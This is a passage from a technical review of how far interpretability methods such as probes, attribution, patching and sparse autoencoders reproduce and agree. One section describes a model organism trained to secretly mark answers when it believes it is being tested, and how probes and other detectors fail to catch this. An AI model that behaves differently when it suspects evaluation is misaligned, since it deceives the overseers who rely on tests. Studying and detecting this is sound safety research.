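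For now, someone who has found a circuit in one Pythia model can reasonably expect another seed to have the same types of components, formed at about the same time, but not necessarily in the same positions or with all the same neurons. Pythia's nine seeds allow a direct test of whether the whole circuit also recurs. Researchers could extract the Mary and John circuit from each seed with the same prompts and settings, identify the heads by the effects of patching them, and check whether the same types of head pass the same information to each other. Repeating the extraction several times on each seed would show how much of the variation comes from the method.

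## Do probes, attribution and circuits agree about the same model?

A second method can expose errors that every rerun of the first would repeat. But probes, attribution and patching measure different things, so their results can differ even when none of them is wrong.

### What each method estimates

Probing tests how well a simple classifier, the probe, can predict a property from a model's activations. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that a probe may score well by memorising which words go with which label. Researchers check for this with control tasks, which give words random labels. If a probe does nearly as well on these, its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about the model.

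Attribution estimates how much each input or component contributes to an output, usually relative to a baseline that stands for missing information. The answer depends on the definition of a contribution even when there is only one input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, with a baseline of 0. The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 0.993. The gradient at $x = 1$ is only $5e^{-5} \approx 0.034$, so a method that uses this gradient would call the input almost irrelevant. Integrated Gradients instead adds up the gradient along the whole path from the baseline:

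$$(1 - 0)\int_0^1 5e^{-5\alpha}\,d\alpha = 1 - e^{-5} \approx 0.993.$$

Both figures are correct. A small change to $x$ would barely affect the output, but $x$ accounts for the entire difference from the baseline.

Patching and ablation estimate the effect of a particular intervention on a particular output, averaged over a set of prompts.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* uses the example of a model refusing harmful requests to show which claims each kind of evidence supports. The table adds attribution to this example, based on the paper's warning about local sensitivity.

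| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A classifier can predict refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Attribution | These words or components affect the refusal score on this prompt, relative to this baseline | They have the same role on other prompts |
| Patching | Changing activations here changes how often the model refuses the tested prompts | This is the only refusal mechanism, or it also handles new attempts to get round refusals |

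In the paper's pilot study, readers could take roughly half of the 186 claims to mean more than the method supported. The paper attributes this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings. For example, "the model encodes refusal" could mean either that a probe can detect refusal or that the model uses what the probe detects.

The paper also argues that patching alone cannot establish that a component was necessary for the answer to one specific prompt, because that is a claim about what would have happened without it. This seems too pessimistic for neural networks. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. The remaining difficulty is deciding what else to hold fixed. In GPT-2 small, for example, a name mover head may look necessary if the researcher freezes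 the backup heads, but unnecessary if they can take over.

### How much do the methods disagree?

Researchers first measured disagreement among attribution methods. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues compared six methods' explanations of the same predictions on four tasks. Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that two methods rank the inputs identically. Krishna and colleagues also interviewed data scientists, and 84% had encountered such disagreements in their daily work.

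In a broader study, *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) tested 14 ways to score feature importance, along with methods for clustering and dimension reduction. They used 25 public datasets, all tables of numbers. They split each dataset at random 100 times, refitted the models, and checked whether each method gave consistent results across splits and agreed with the other methods on the same split.

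One of their measures, average overlap, compares the top $k$ features in two rankings:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{d=1}^{k}\frac{|A_d \cap B_d|}{d},$$

where $A_d$ and $B_d$ are the top $d$ features in each. If one method ranks income, age and debt in that order and another ranks income, debt and age, the overlaps are 1, 0.5 and 1, for an average of 0.83.

Most feature rankings changed considerably between splits. On one genetic dataset, a method based on random forests scored over 0.9 for agreement with itself, while every other method scored below 0.3. Different methods also agreed poorly about which features mattered. They agreed better about how to group the data, with most pairs scoring around 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. More accurate models did not have more stable interpretations.

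Many of the 14 methods explain different models, which complicates comparing them. For example, the coefficients of a linear model describe that model, while a saliency map describes a neural network. Two models can be equally accurate but rely on different features, and correct explanations of them should then differ. Gan and colleagues found that scores from shuffling a feature's values agreed better with the built-in scores of the model they were applied to, which suggests that some of the disagreement between methods comes from differences between the models.

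In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared methods inside one language model, GPT-2 small. They trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using 32,768 SAE latents from layer 7. They used three attribution methods to score how much each latent contributed to a probe's output. They then changed the latents' activations one at a time and measured how far GPT-2's next-word prediction shifted between "wonderful" and "awful".

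For a probe with one hidden layer, the attribution methods' rankings of 116 latents correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at 0.28 at most. The strength of the probe's own connections to each latent was almost unrelated to any of the attribution scores. For a linear probe, the weights predicted the direction of the effects moderately well (correlation 0.41), while the attribution scores did not predict it at all.

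Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods isn't evidence that they reflect causal effects. But the attribution scores explained the probe's output, while the interventions measured effects on the word GPT-2 predicts next. A latent can help a probe classify a review as negative without affecting GPT-2's next word, so some of the mismatch between the scores and the intervention effects would arise even if every score were exact.

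Simple arithmetic may explain the failure to predict direction. For a linear probe, latent $j$ with weight $w_j$ and activation $x_j$ gets the score

$$w_j(x_j - \bar{x}_j),$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is its average activation in the baseline sentences. If the test sentences resemble the baseline ones, $x_j$ will be above $\bar{x}_j$ about as much as below it, and the average score will be close to zero whatever the weight. The sign of that average is then mostly noise. Consistent with this, scores for individual sentences predicted direction better than the averages did.

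### Different questions or a real conflict?

Sarpong and Commey argue that many reported disagreements arise because attribution methods compute different quantities. Every method has to define what it means for a feature to be absent, what to compare the input with, and how to move between the two. When methods make different choices, "it would be strange if they agreed".

Suppose a model's output is $x_1$, and a second input $x_2$ always has the same value as $x_1$ in the data. Both are 1 in the example being explained and 0 on average. SHAP is based on Shapley values, which score each input by how much the output changes when that input is revealed, averaged over every possible order of revealing the inputs. If an absent input takes a random value from the data, independently of the other input, only revealing $x_1$ changes the output, so $x_1$ scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0. If the method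 instead infers absent inputs from the revealed ones, revealing either input also determines the other. The whole change in output then comes from whichever input is revealed first, so each scores 0.5. The first pair of scores shows which input the model uses, and the second shows which inputs carry information about its output. Patching and probing differ in much the same way, because patching tests what the model uses and probing tests what information is present.

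Sarpong and Commey propose four steps for investigating a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare their baselines and how they treat absent features.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by comparing it with a more expensive, more precise calculation.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the earlier steps reveal no difference that could explain it.

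Xie and Al-Moubayed's comparison with interventions would stop at the first step, because the outputs differ. A case in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reaches the third. The study compared activation patching with attribution patching, its gradient-based approximation, in models that control robots. For one model and one type of change to the instructions, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of all the changes tested, but the effect measured by activation patching was negative. Attribution patching is meant to estimate that same effect, so the estimate was wrong.

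The protocol is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but Sarpong and Commey go too far when they say that disagreement between methods with different settings reflects "the choices, not the model". In their example, the gradient gives 0.034 and Integrated Gradients gives 0.993 because the function has levelled off. The two would agree if the function were a straight line, so the gap gives some information about the function, though it doesn't show that either method has failed.

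One might hope to settle disagreements by testing which explanation is more faithful, but the tests can conflict too. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. To see how, suppose a model scores a film review as

$$0.1 + 0.6\max(a, b) + 0.2c,$$

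where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1 if the review contains "superb", "brilliant" and "enjoyable" respectively, and 0 if not. A review with all three scores 0.9. One explanation picks out "superb" and another picks out "enjoyable".

A sufficiency test keeps only the chosen word. The score is 0.7 with "superb" alone and 0.3 with "enjoyable" alone, so "superb" ranks higher. A comprehensiveness test deletes the chosen word. The score stays at 0.9 without "superb", because "brilliant" has the same effect, but falls to 0.7 without "enjoyable", so "enjoyable" ranks higher. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of test should depend on what the explanation claims and what people need it for. The sufficiency test suits someone who wants to know which words would have been enough for a good score, and the comprehensiveness test suits someone who wants to know which word to remove to lower it.

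### A successful probe and an ablation with no effect

The same reasoning applies when a probe finds a property and removing it changes nothing. Suppose a model's activation consists of two numbers, $h = (t, q)$. The first is 1 if the text contains a toxic quotation and −1 if it doesn't. The second is the evidence that the next word should be "removed". A probe that reads the direction $v = (1, 0)$ detects toxicity perfectly. The model's score for "removed" is $w \cdot h$ with $w = (0, 1)$, so it equals $q$. Ablating the probe's direction gives

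$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)v = (0, q), \qquad w \cdot h' = q = w \cdot h.$$

The activation contains information about toxicity, as the probe shows, but the ablation shows that the score for "removed" doesn't depend on that information.

The model could still be using toxicity. Suppose the activation held two copies, $h = (t, t, q)$, and the output used only the second. Removing the first would still have no effect, even though the output depended on toxicity. Toxicity could also matter for some other output. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that, in a particle physics network, removing latents that reliably tracked physical properties did not change the network's estimate of a particle's direction. The paper argues that a latent's causal role has to be stated relative to a particular output.

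Studies of trained models differ on whether removing the directions that probes find affects the model's behaviour. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined a network that solves puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. Probes could read many facts about a puzzle from the network's activations, but removing the probes' directions had little more effect than removing random ones. By contrast, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that removing a probe's direction for the truth of a statement changed a language model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. Removing 16 SAE latents, chosen because they aligned with the probe and affected the output, changed it on 12.1%, compared with 0.7% for random latents.

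A probe that is equally accurate at every layer doesn't show where a computation happens. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe was perfectly accurate at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, while interventions had their largest effect at layer 5.

### Tracing what a probe reads

A circuit analysis normally works backwards from the model's output. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, work backwards from a probe instead, using a method they call concept-targeted attribution:

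1. Train a probe for a concept such as toxicity, which gives a direction $\theta$ in the residual stream.
2. Run a prompt through the model and calculate the probe's score, $S = \theta \cdot x$, from the activation $x$.
3. Replace the model's MLPs with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but rebuild an MLP's output from a few active features.
4. Trace which features raised or lowered $S$, and through which connections.

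They then compared the features in this graph with those in an ordinary next-word graph, and removed different groups of features. In Gemma 2 2B, the results for toxicity and truthfulness were as follows.

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next word changed | Truthfulness score | Next word changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
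| Only in the next-word graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, the second row resembles the two-number example. Removing features that only the probe depended on reduced the probe's score by more than half but didn't change any predicted words.

Palit and colleagues conclude that recognising a concept and choosing a word involve separate circuits. The last row makes this doubtful, because removing the features in both graphs lowered both scores the most and also changed many words. The way the features were selected also produces part of the separation. A feature that appears only in the probe's graph is one that the tracing method already found unimportant for the next word, so removing it should rarely change that word. The experiment confirms the tracing method's finding but doesn't show that the model uses separate circuits.

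The graphs are more informative about what the probes were reading. Although Palit and colleagues had tried to separate toxic intent from toxic vocabulary in the probe's training data, two features in the first layer carried most of the signal, one for insults about people's intelligence and the other for swear words and slurs. The most informative feature for sentiment was about equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it probably responded to film reviews in general. A leading feature for truthfulness responded to place names, which were common in false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", so someone who saw only the probe's accuracy could easily have thought it detected truth itself.

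### A model trained to reveal the answer

When two methods disagree about a language model, it is usually hard to tell which has failed, because nobody knows the right answer. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built a model for which the answer is known. It is a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a property that researchers want to study. They wanted to detect when a model recognises that someone is testing it but doesn't say so, because such a model might behave better in tests than in ordinary use.

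Researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are taking a test. Further training largely removed remarks about tests from the model's written reasoning but kept the symbol. The symbol appeared in 5.0% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. This rose to 94.3% when the prompt said the conversation was an evaluation and fell to 0.0% when the prompt said it was not.

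Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations using three families of methods: ten probes; 22 versions of the Jacobian Lens, which translates an activation into the words it makes the model likely to produce; and Activation Oracles, copies of the model trained to answer questions about an activation. They built all of these on the original model, so none could have learned what the symbol meant.

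The table gives the score of the best version of each method just before the model began reasoning. A score is the probability that the method ranks a prompt that led to the symbol above one that didn't, so 0.5 is chance.

| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real users' conversations) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning questions) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
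| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

No method was reliable, and all three were near chance on Triggers. The probe did well on WildChat and failed on EvalAwareBench, while the oracle did the reverse. The BBH scores mean little, because the first word of a prompt predicted the symbol with a score of 0.97. Choosing the best version of each method on these same prompts also makes the scores higher than they would be on new ones. The scores summarise whole sets of prompts, so they don't show whether the methods flagged the same individual prompts.

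Some methods may have scored badly because they detect a different kind of suspicion from the one the symbol marks. The symbol tended to appear on prompts where the original model had remarked that the question looked like a test question. It was slightly less likely to appear where the original model had suspected that someone was testing its behaviour. A method that detected only the second kind of suspicion would score badly even if it worked perfectly. The model might also recognise some tests only during its reasoning, after the activations in the table, but later activations gave no consistent improvement.

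A direction can control a behaviour without predicting when it will occur, the reverse of the usual gap between probes and interventions. TH-16, a direction taken from earlier work, scored between 0.44 and 0.49 on the three sets other than BBH, so it failed as a detector on those sets. Adding it to the model's activations raised the rate of the symbol on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 0.2%.

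### When can two methods confirm each other?

Two methods can confirm each other only if their results bear on the same claim, and the results of a probe and an ablation usually don't. If a probe appears to detect toxicity and removing its direction changes the model's answers, the first result suggests that the direction encodes toxicity, and the second suggests that the model uses the direction. Concluding that the model uses information about toxicity requires both, but neither is evidence for the other. If the probe actually detects swear words, the ablation will remove information about swear words, and both experiments will appear to support the wrong conclusion. A better check would use toxic texts without swear words and harmless texts with them.

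Concept-targeted attribution has the same limitation as a way to confirm a probe. It starts from the probe's score, so it will correctly trace even a mistaken score to its source. Inspecting the features can expose the mistake, as with the place names, but a clear graph is not independent evidence that the probe's label is correct.

The methods must also have different weaknesses. For example, zero ablation and gradients can both test the claim that an attention head contributes to the answer "Mary". Zero ablation can mislead because it gives later components an abnormal input. A gradient measured on the original prompt avoids this problem because the model runs normally, but it can miss a large contribution where the output has levelled off. If both methods show a large effect in the same direction, neither weakness explains the agreement, although a poor choice of prompts or output score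 could still affect both.

If both methods found that the head had no effect, their agreement would be much weaker evidence. When a backup head can do the same job, both methods can miss the original head's contribution for the same reason, as in the earlier example with two interchangeable edges.

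## When do agreeing results mislead?

Agreeing results can mislead when they depend mainly on something that every repetition shares, such as the text, an autoencoder's starting weights or a flaw in an estimate. As an extreme hypothetical, a circuit-finding method that always returned the same 200 edges, whatever the task, would give identical results across prompts and settings, but this would not be evidence that the circuit does anything. Researchers can detect this dependence by changing or removing the suspected cause and checking whether the result persists.

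### Interpretable features in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs need a trained model to produce interpretable latents. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. Some copies kept the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. As a further control, they gave the trained models a new random vector for every token, so the same word had a different vector each time it occurred.

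They scored latents much as Paulo and Belrose had, by how well a language model's descriptions predicted the latents' activity on other text. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores were about the same whether the weights were trained or random. With fresh random vectors, the scores were near chance. The gap in scores between trained and random weights was larger in the smallest models.

A random network can do this well because it still gives the word "river" similar activations each time it occurs. An SAE can therefore find a latent for "river", which is easy to describe. To check how specific the latents were to single tokens, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each latent's activity,

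$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the activity that falls on token $t$. A latent that responds only to "river" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models the entropy increased in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In random ones it tended to stay low. Entropy thus revealed a difference that the interpretability scores had missed.

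Two random networks would probably both yield a latent for "river", though Heap and colleagues didn't match latents between networks. The latent's description would be correct in both cases, but the agreement wouldn't show that training had produced the feature.

This problem may be less serious outside language. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language differs because its concepts often correspond to rare words, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't be rare.

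### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, activity in parts of its brain seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had deliberately tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a form that is harder to fix. In its example, BERT, a language model, was given random weights and processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the main directions in the model's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

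Repeating the analysis would expose only one of these errors. If none of 200 directions is related to sentiment, about ten will still pass a test at the 5% level. In another random network, a different ten would pass, so the disagreement would be a warning. But the probe would probably succeed again, because a random network preserves some information about which words are in a sentence, and words like "awful" predict a bad review. The probe's repeated success would not show that the network had learned to recognise sentiment.

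The remedy is to run the whole analysis on randomised networks too. As in Gröger and colleagues' calibration, the p-value is the share of all scores, counting the trained network's own, that equal or exceed the trained network's score. With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The comparison also gives a more realistic estimate of the effect's size. Suppose a probe is 80% accurate on the trained network and about 70% accurate on the randomised ones. Training then accounts for roughly 10 percentage points of the accuracy, not the 30 by which the probe beats guessing at 50%.

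Other controls include randomising a single block, which tests whether that block matters, and comparing the model with a partly trained version, which can show when a result appears during training. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls these tests a low bar. A result can depend on training and still be one of many explanations that fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of such explanations for a tiny network.

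### Autoencoders with frozen parts

Researchers can also randomise the interpretability method instead of the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this with SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained the rest of the SAE. In another, they fixed the encoder instead. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, they trained the decoder directions but kept each direction's cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

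Frozen SAEs scored close to fully trained ones, with 0.87 compared with 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for causal editing. The editing test swaps some of a latent's values between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo", to see whether the model will place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

However, the frozen scores in such comparisons come from different SAEs. The table shows three of the measures for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma, averaged over three seeds. The probing test classifies texts using only the most informative latent, and guessing would score 0.5.

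| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Fixed random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No frozen version matched the trained SAE on everything. The soft-frozen SAE also had more freedom to learn than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start $r$ can have the form

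$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. Training can therefore give a latent a cosine of 0.6 with almost any feature. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the standard deviation of the cosine between random directions is only 0.02, so 0.6 is a very substantial alignment.

The fixed decoder is a cleaner control because its directions aren't trained, although their values were drawn to match the overall spread of Gemma's activations. Its editing score of 0.554 is only slightly above the score of about 0.5 that an edit with no effect would get, because the score averages how often the edit changes what it should and how often it leaves everything else alone. At layer 19, the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 and the frozen ones between 0.49 and 0.51. This agreement is better evidence that none of them worked at that layer than that random SAEs are as good as trained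 ones.

The probing result is harder to dismiss because, with 73,728 latents to choose from, one will often correlate with the concept even if its decoder direction is random. Finding a latent that predicts sentiment in each of several models' SAEs would therefore be weak evidence that the models share a sentiment feature. Korznikov and colleagues propose that new SAEs should have to beat the frozen versions by a clear margin. Fully trained SAEs had significantly better probing scores in 21 of 30 comparisons, but the margin was often small.

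### Starting from the same place

Two SAEs can also agree because they began with the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose noted that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a large public collection for Gemma 2, used the same seed. SAEs with the same seed and dimensions usually start with the same directions.

Suppose that two SAEs both have a latent that starts in direction $r$, and that training moves each latent until its cosine with $r$ is $c$. The resulting directions are

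$$a = c\,r + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,u, \qquad b = c\,r + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,v,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are at right angles to $r$. If the SAEs learned unrelated things, $u$ and $v$ are also roughly at right angles to each other, and the cosine between $a$ and $b$ is about $c^2$. With $c = 0.8$ the latents would match at 0.64, and with $c = 0.84$ they would reach the usual threshold of 0.7. An SAE with this many matches would appear highly reproducible, but the matches would come entirely from the shared start.

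Whether this happens in practice depends on how far the decoder directions move during training. Korznikov and colleagues found that after 5% of its training, one SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, although most of its decoder directions had barely moved. After 10% of training, the cosines with the starting directions were still around 0.8 or higher. But Korznikov and colleagues reported this movement only for one SAE and the first tenth of its training.

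Directions must move much further in some fully trained SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues' 96 SAEs for GPT-2 started from different weights, yet a typical latent had a counterpart in about three quarters of the other SAEs. Random starting directions in that space would have a similarity of at most 0.16 on average, so they could not have reached the 0.7 threshold for a counterpart without moving.

*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* suggests how both findings can be true. SAEs trained on a small transformer that did arithmetic modulo 113 reached their final reconstruction accuracy within 20 passes through the training data (epochs). At that stage, SAEs from different seeds matched each other no better than random ones would. Their match score kept rising for over 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, about 2.4 times the random score. Good reconstruction also came before agreement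 in three Pythia models. If training stops because reconstruction looks good, the SAE may still be close to its random start.

Researchers can recognise this artefact by measuring how well the SAEs match at several points during training. SAEs with different starting weights begin with almost no agreement and gain it as they learn from the data, whereas SAEs with the same starting weights agree perfectly before training, so any change in their agreement must at first be a decrease. Researchers can instead give each SAE its own seed and report how far its directions moved.

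### A match between rotated models

A shared start might also explain a puzzling result in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, in which Jordan McCann compared nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models trained from different seeds. McCann trained a separate SAE on each model and found that the decoder directions had a mean maximum cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 at intermediate layers. For SAEs with 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions, random directions would score at most about 0.18.

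McCann also found that the models' activation spaces differed by what looked like a random rotation. An SAE trained on one model failed on another, and at most layers its reconstruction was worse than using the average activation for every token. After McCann rotated the second model's activations to match the first, the same SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

These results are hard to reconcile. Suppose one model represents French text in direction $f$. If the second model's space is rotated by $R$, it should represent French text in direction $Rf$, which for a random rotation in 512 dimensions is almost at right angles to $f$. SAEs that learned this feature should have a latent near $f$ in the first model and near $Rf$ in the second, so without correcting for the rotation, their latents should match no better than chance. The match also can't be explained by the activations occupying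 only a few dimensions, because the rotation would move those dimensions too.

McCann's explanation is that the decoders are aligned while the encoders read from rotated spaces. But a decoder must rebuild activations in its own model's space, so if it follows the model's features, it should rotate too.

If the SAEs started from the same weights and their decoders hardly moved, that would explain all the results. The decoders would match because they began in the same place, and each encoder would have failed on another model because it had learned to use them for its own. By the calculation above, a match of 0.91 to 0.93 would require each decoder direction to keep a cosine of about 0.95 or 0.96 with its starting direction.

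Neither the paper nor McCann's post about it, *Features of SAEs are universal*, reports which seeds the SAEs used, so the cause of the match is unknown. It is easy to reuse a seed by accident. The example settings in Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, a guide to a popular software library, include a seed of 42, and anyone who copied them for several SAEs would give them all the same seed. There is no evidence that McCann did this.

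Applying the rotation to the decoder directions and then matching them again would help distinguish the explanations:

| Explanation | Match before rotation | Match after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Decoders follow each model's features | Near chance | High |
| Decoders stay near a shared start | High | Near chance |

McCann reports only the match before rotation. Retraining the SAEs with different seeds would be an even more direct test, because the match should disappear if it came from a shared initialization.

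The successful repair by rotation is also weaker evidence of shared features than it appears. In a smaller model that McCann trained to match brackets, the repaired reconstructions explained 97.6% to 99.0% of the variance. But the same kind of SAE explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same average and covariance as the activations. A rotation that only aligned the overall shape of the two sets of activations could therefore account for most of the recovery, even if individual features didn't correspond.

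McCann's better evidence comes from testing whether the same latents are active on the same text. In the Pythia models, the average correlation rose from at most 0.08 before rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 afterward. This supports some real correspondence between the models' features, but far less than a decoder match above 0.9 would suggest.

### Errors that recur

New seeds and prompts can't expose an error that a method makes every time, and neither can a stability guarantee like the one in *Certified Circuits*.

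In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuits that language models use to rate text. They studied five models and five tasks, including judging grammar and predicting the star rating of Yelp reviews. They used a form of edge attribution patching that also follows connections between token positions.

They tested each circuit by starting with a corrupted prompt and restoring the original signals on the circuit's edges. If $r(C)$ is the average rating that the model then predicts, the faithfulness of circuit $C$ is

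$$\frac{r(C) - r_{\text{corrupted}}}{r_{\text{original}} - r_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If the original prompt gets a rating of 4 and the corrupted one gets 2, a circuit that brings the rating back to 3.9 scores 0.95. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, 200 or fewer edges recovered nearly all of the difference, while randomly chosen edges recovered almost none.

Gemma 3 12B was an exception on two tasks, Yelp and a test of which answer people would prefer. Its circuits had faithfulness near zero, so they did no better than random edges. Yet when Feldhus and colleagues split the data in half and traced a circuit on each half, the two circuits overlapped by 22.4% for Yelp and 25.6% for the preference task, compared with 0.5% to 6.8% for random edges. Two circuits of equal size with these overlaps share about 37% and 41% of their edges. This agreement is clearly more than chance, though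 far below the 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues suggest for a stable circuit. Someone who checked only whether the overlap beat a random baseline would have accepted these circuits.

Feldhus and colleagues think Gemma 3 12B mixes judgment with other abilities, so no small set of edges can reproduce a rating. If so, the edges would be real parts of a much larger mechanism. Alternatively, the method may consistently overestimate the importance of certain edges. Adding more edges would help decide between these explanations, as would patching the highest-ranked edges one at a time and comparing the measured effects with the estimates.

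Gradient estimates can be wrong in a consistent way. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann replaced the output of each of a Pythia model's six layers with its average, which raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 5.10 to 6.04. Attribution patching estimated increases of only 0.01 to 0.37, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.05 with the measured effects. Integrated Gradients gave estimates of 5.01 to 5.97. Replacing a whole layer is a much larger change than patching one edge, so the errors for single edges may be smaller. But where this error occurs, rerunning the same calculation on new prompts is likely to reproduce it.

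SAEs can also be consistently biased towards common features. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The most common features were active in about 6% of cases, and the rarest in about 3 in a million. Three of the four kinds of SAE they tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

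These figures are compatible because, with this distribution of frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity. An SAE can therefore reconstruct the data fairly well while missing most of the features.

Korznikov and colleagues didn't compare seeds in this experiment. But frequency is a property of the data, so another SAE would probably find many of the same common features and miss many of the same rare ones. Consistent with this, Song and colleagues found much higher agreement between seeds for common latents in Pythia. The features that two SAEs share could all be real, but their agreement would not be evidence that the SAEs had found every feature. A useful control is to add a known rare feature to the data and check whether the SAE finds it.

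Repeating an experiment with different seeds does expose some failures. *Beyond SAEs* reports an experiment with about 12,000 true features in which standard and TopK SAEs explained similar amounts of variance, 44% and 41%. On one measure, the standard SAEs scored 0.78 for recovering the true features and 0.62 for consistency between seeds, while the TopK SAEs scored 0.23 and 0.15. The TopK SAEs failed differently with each seed, so comparing seeds would have revealed the problem even if the true features had been unknown.

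### Several tests, one assumption

Experiments that look very different can depend on the same mistaken assumption. Suppose a model can either add or multiply two numbers. An attention head has activation $a = 1$ for addition prompts and $a = -1$ for multiplication prompts. Later components score the sum higher than the product by $a \cdot c$, where $c$ depends on the rest of the prompt. The value of $c$ is 1 for every prompt the researcher studies but 0 for prompts with a different wording.

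A probe can read the requested operation from the attention head. Ablating the head removes the model's preference for the right answer, and restoring its activation brings the preference back. All three results support the claim that the head supplies the requested operation to the rest of the model. But copying the activation into a prompt with the other wording has no effect. The three tests relied on the assumption that the head plays the same role regardless of the rest of the prompt, and more prompts with the original wording would not have tested that assumption.

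Feldhus and colleagues ran a transfer test of this kind. They had identified components that a model used both to give a rating from 1 to 5 and to answer a yes-or-no question about the same text. Restoring signals to these components' circuits usually recovered the rating, and ablating their edges destroyed it. They concluded that the components carry a general judgment, which later components turn into the required format.

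They then copied the components' activations from a prompt with a five-star rating into a yes-or-no prompt that would normally get a negative answer. In Qwen2.5 7B, this changed the answer to positive at least 99% of the time on four of the five tasks. But across all the models, it did so more than half the time in only 7 of 24 combinations of model and task, and in several it almost never worked.

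Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the later components, which they think respond to the transferred pattern in some models but not others. In support, they found that steering along a single direction could still change ratings where the transfer failed. They acknowledge that the pattern might be specific to the rating format. A further control would copy the activations from one yes-or-no prompt to another. If this worked where the original transfer failed, the copied activations would carry the judgment in a form that depends on the format. If it also failed, they would carry too little of the judgment to determine the answer.

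A successful transfer also needs a control, because the activation may carry the answer instead of the operation. For example, 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 both equal 4, so a researcher could copy the head's activation from each into a prompt about 3 and 5. If the head carries the operation, the activation from 2 + 2 should push the model towards 8 and the one from 2 × 2 towards 15. If both have the same effect, the head probably carries the number 4, or the transfer has disrupted the model.

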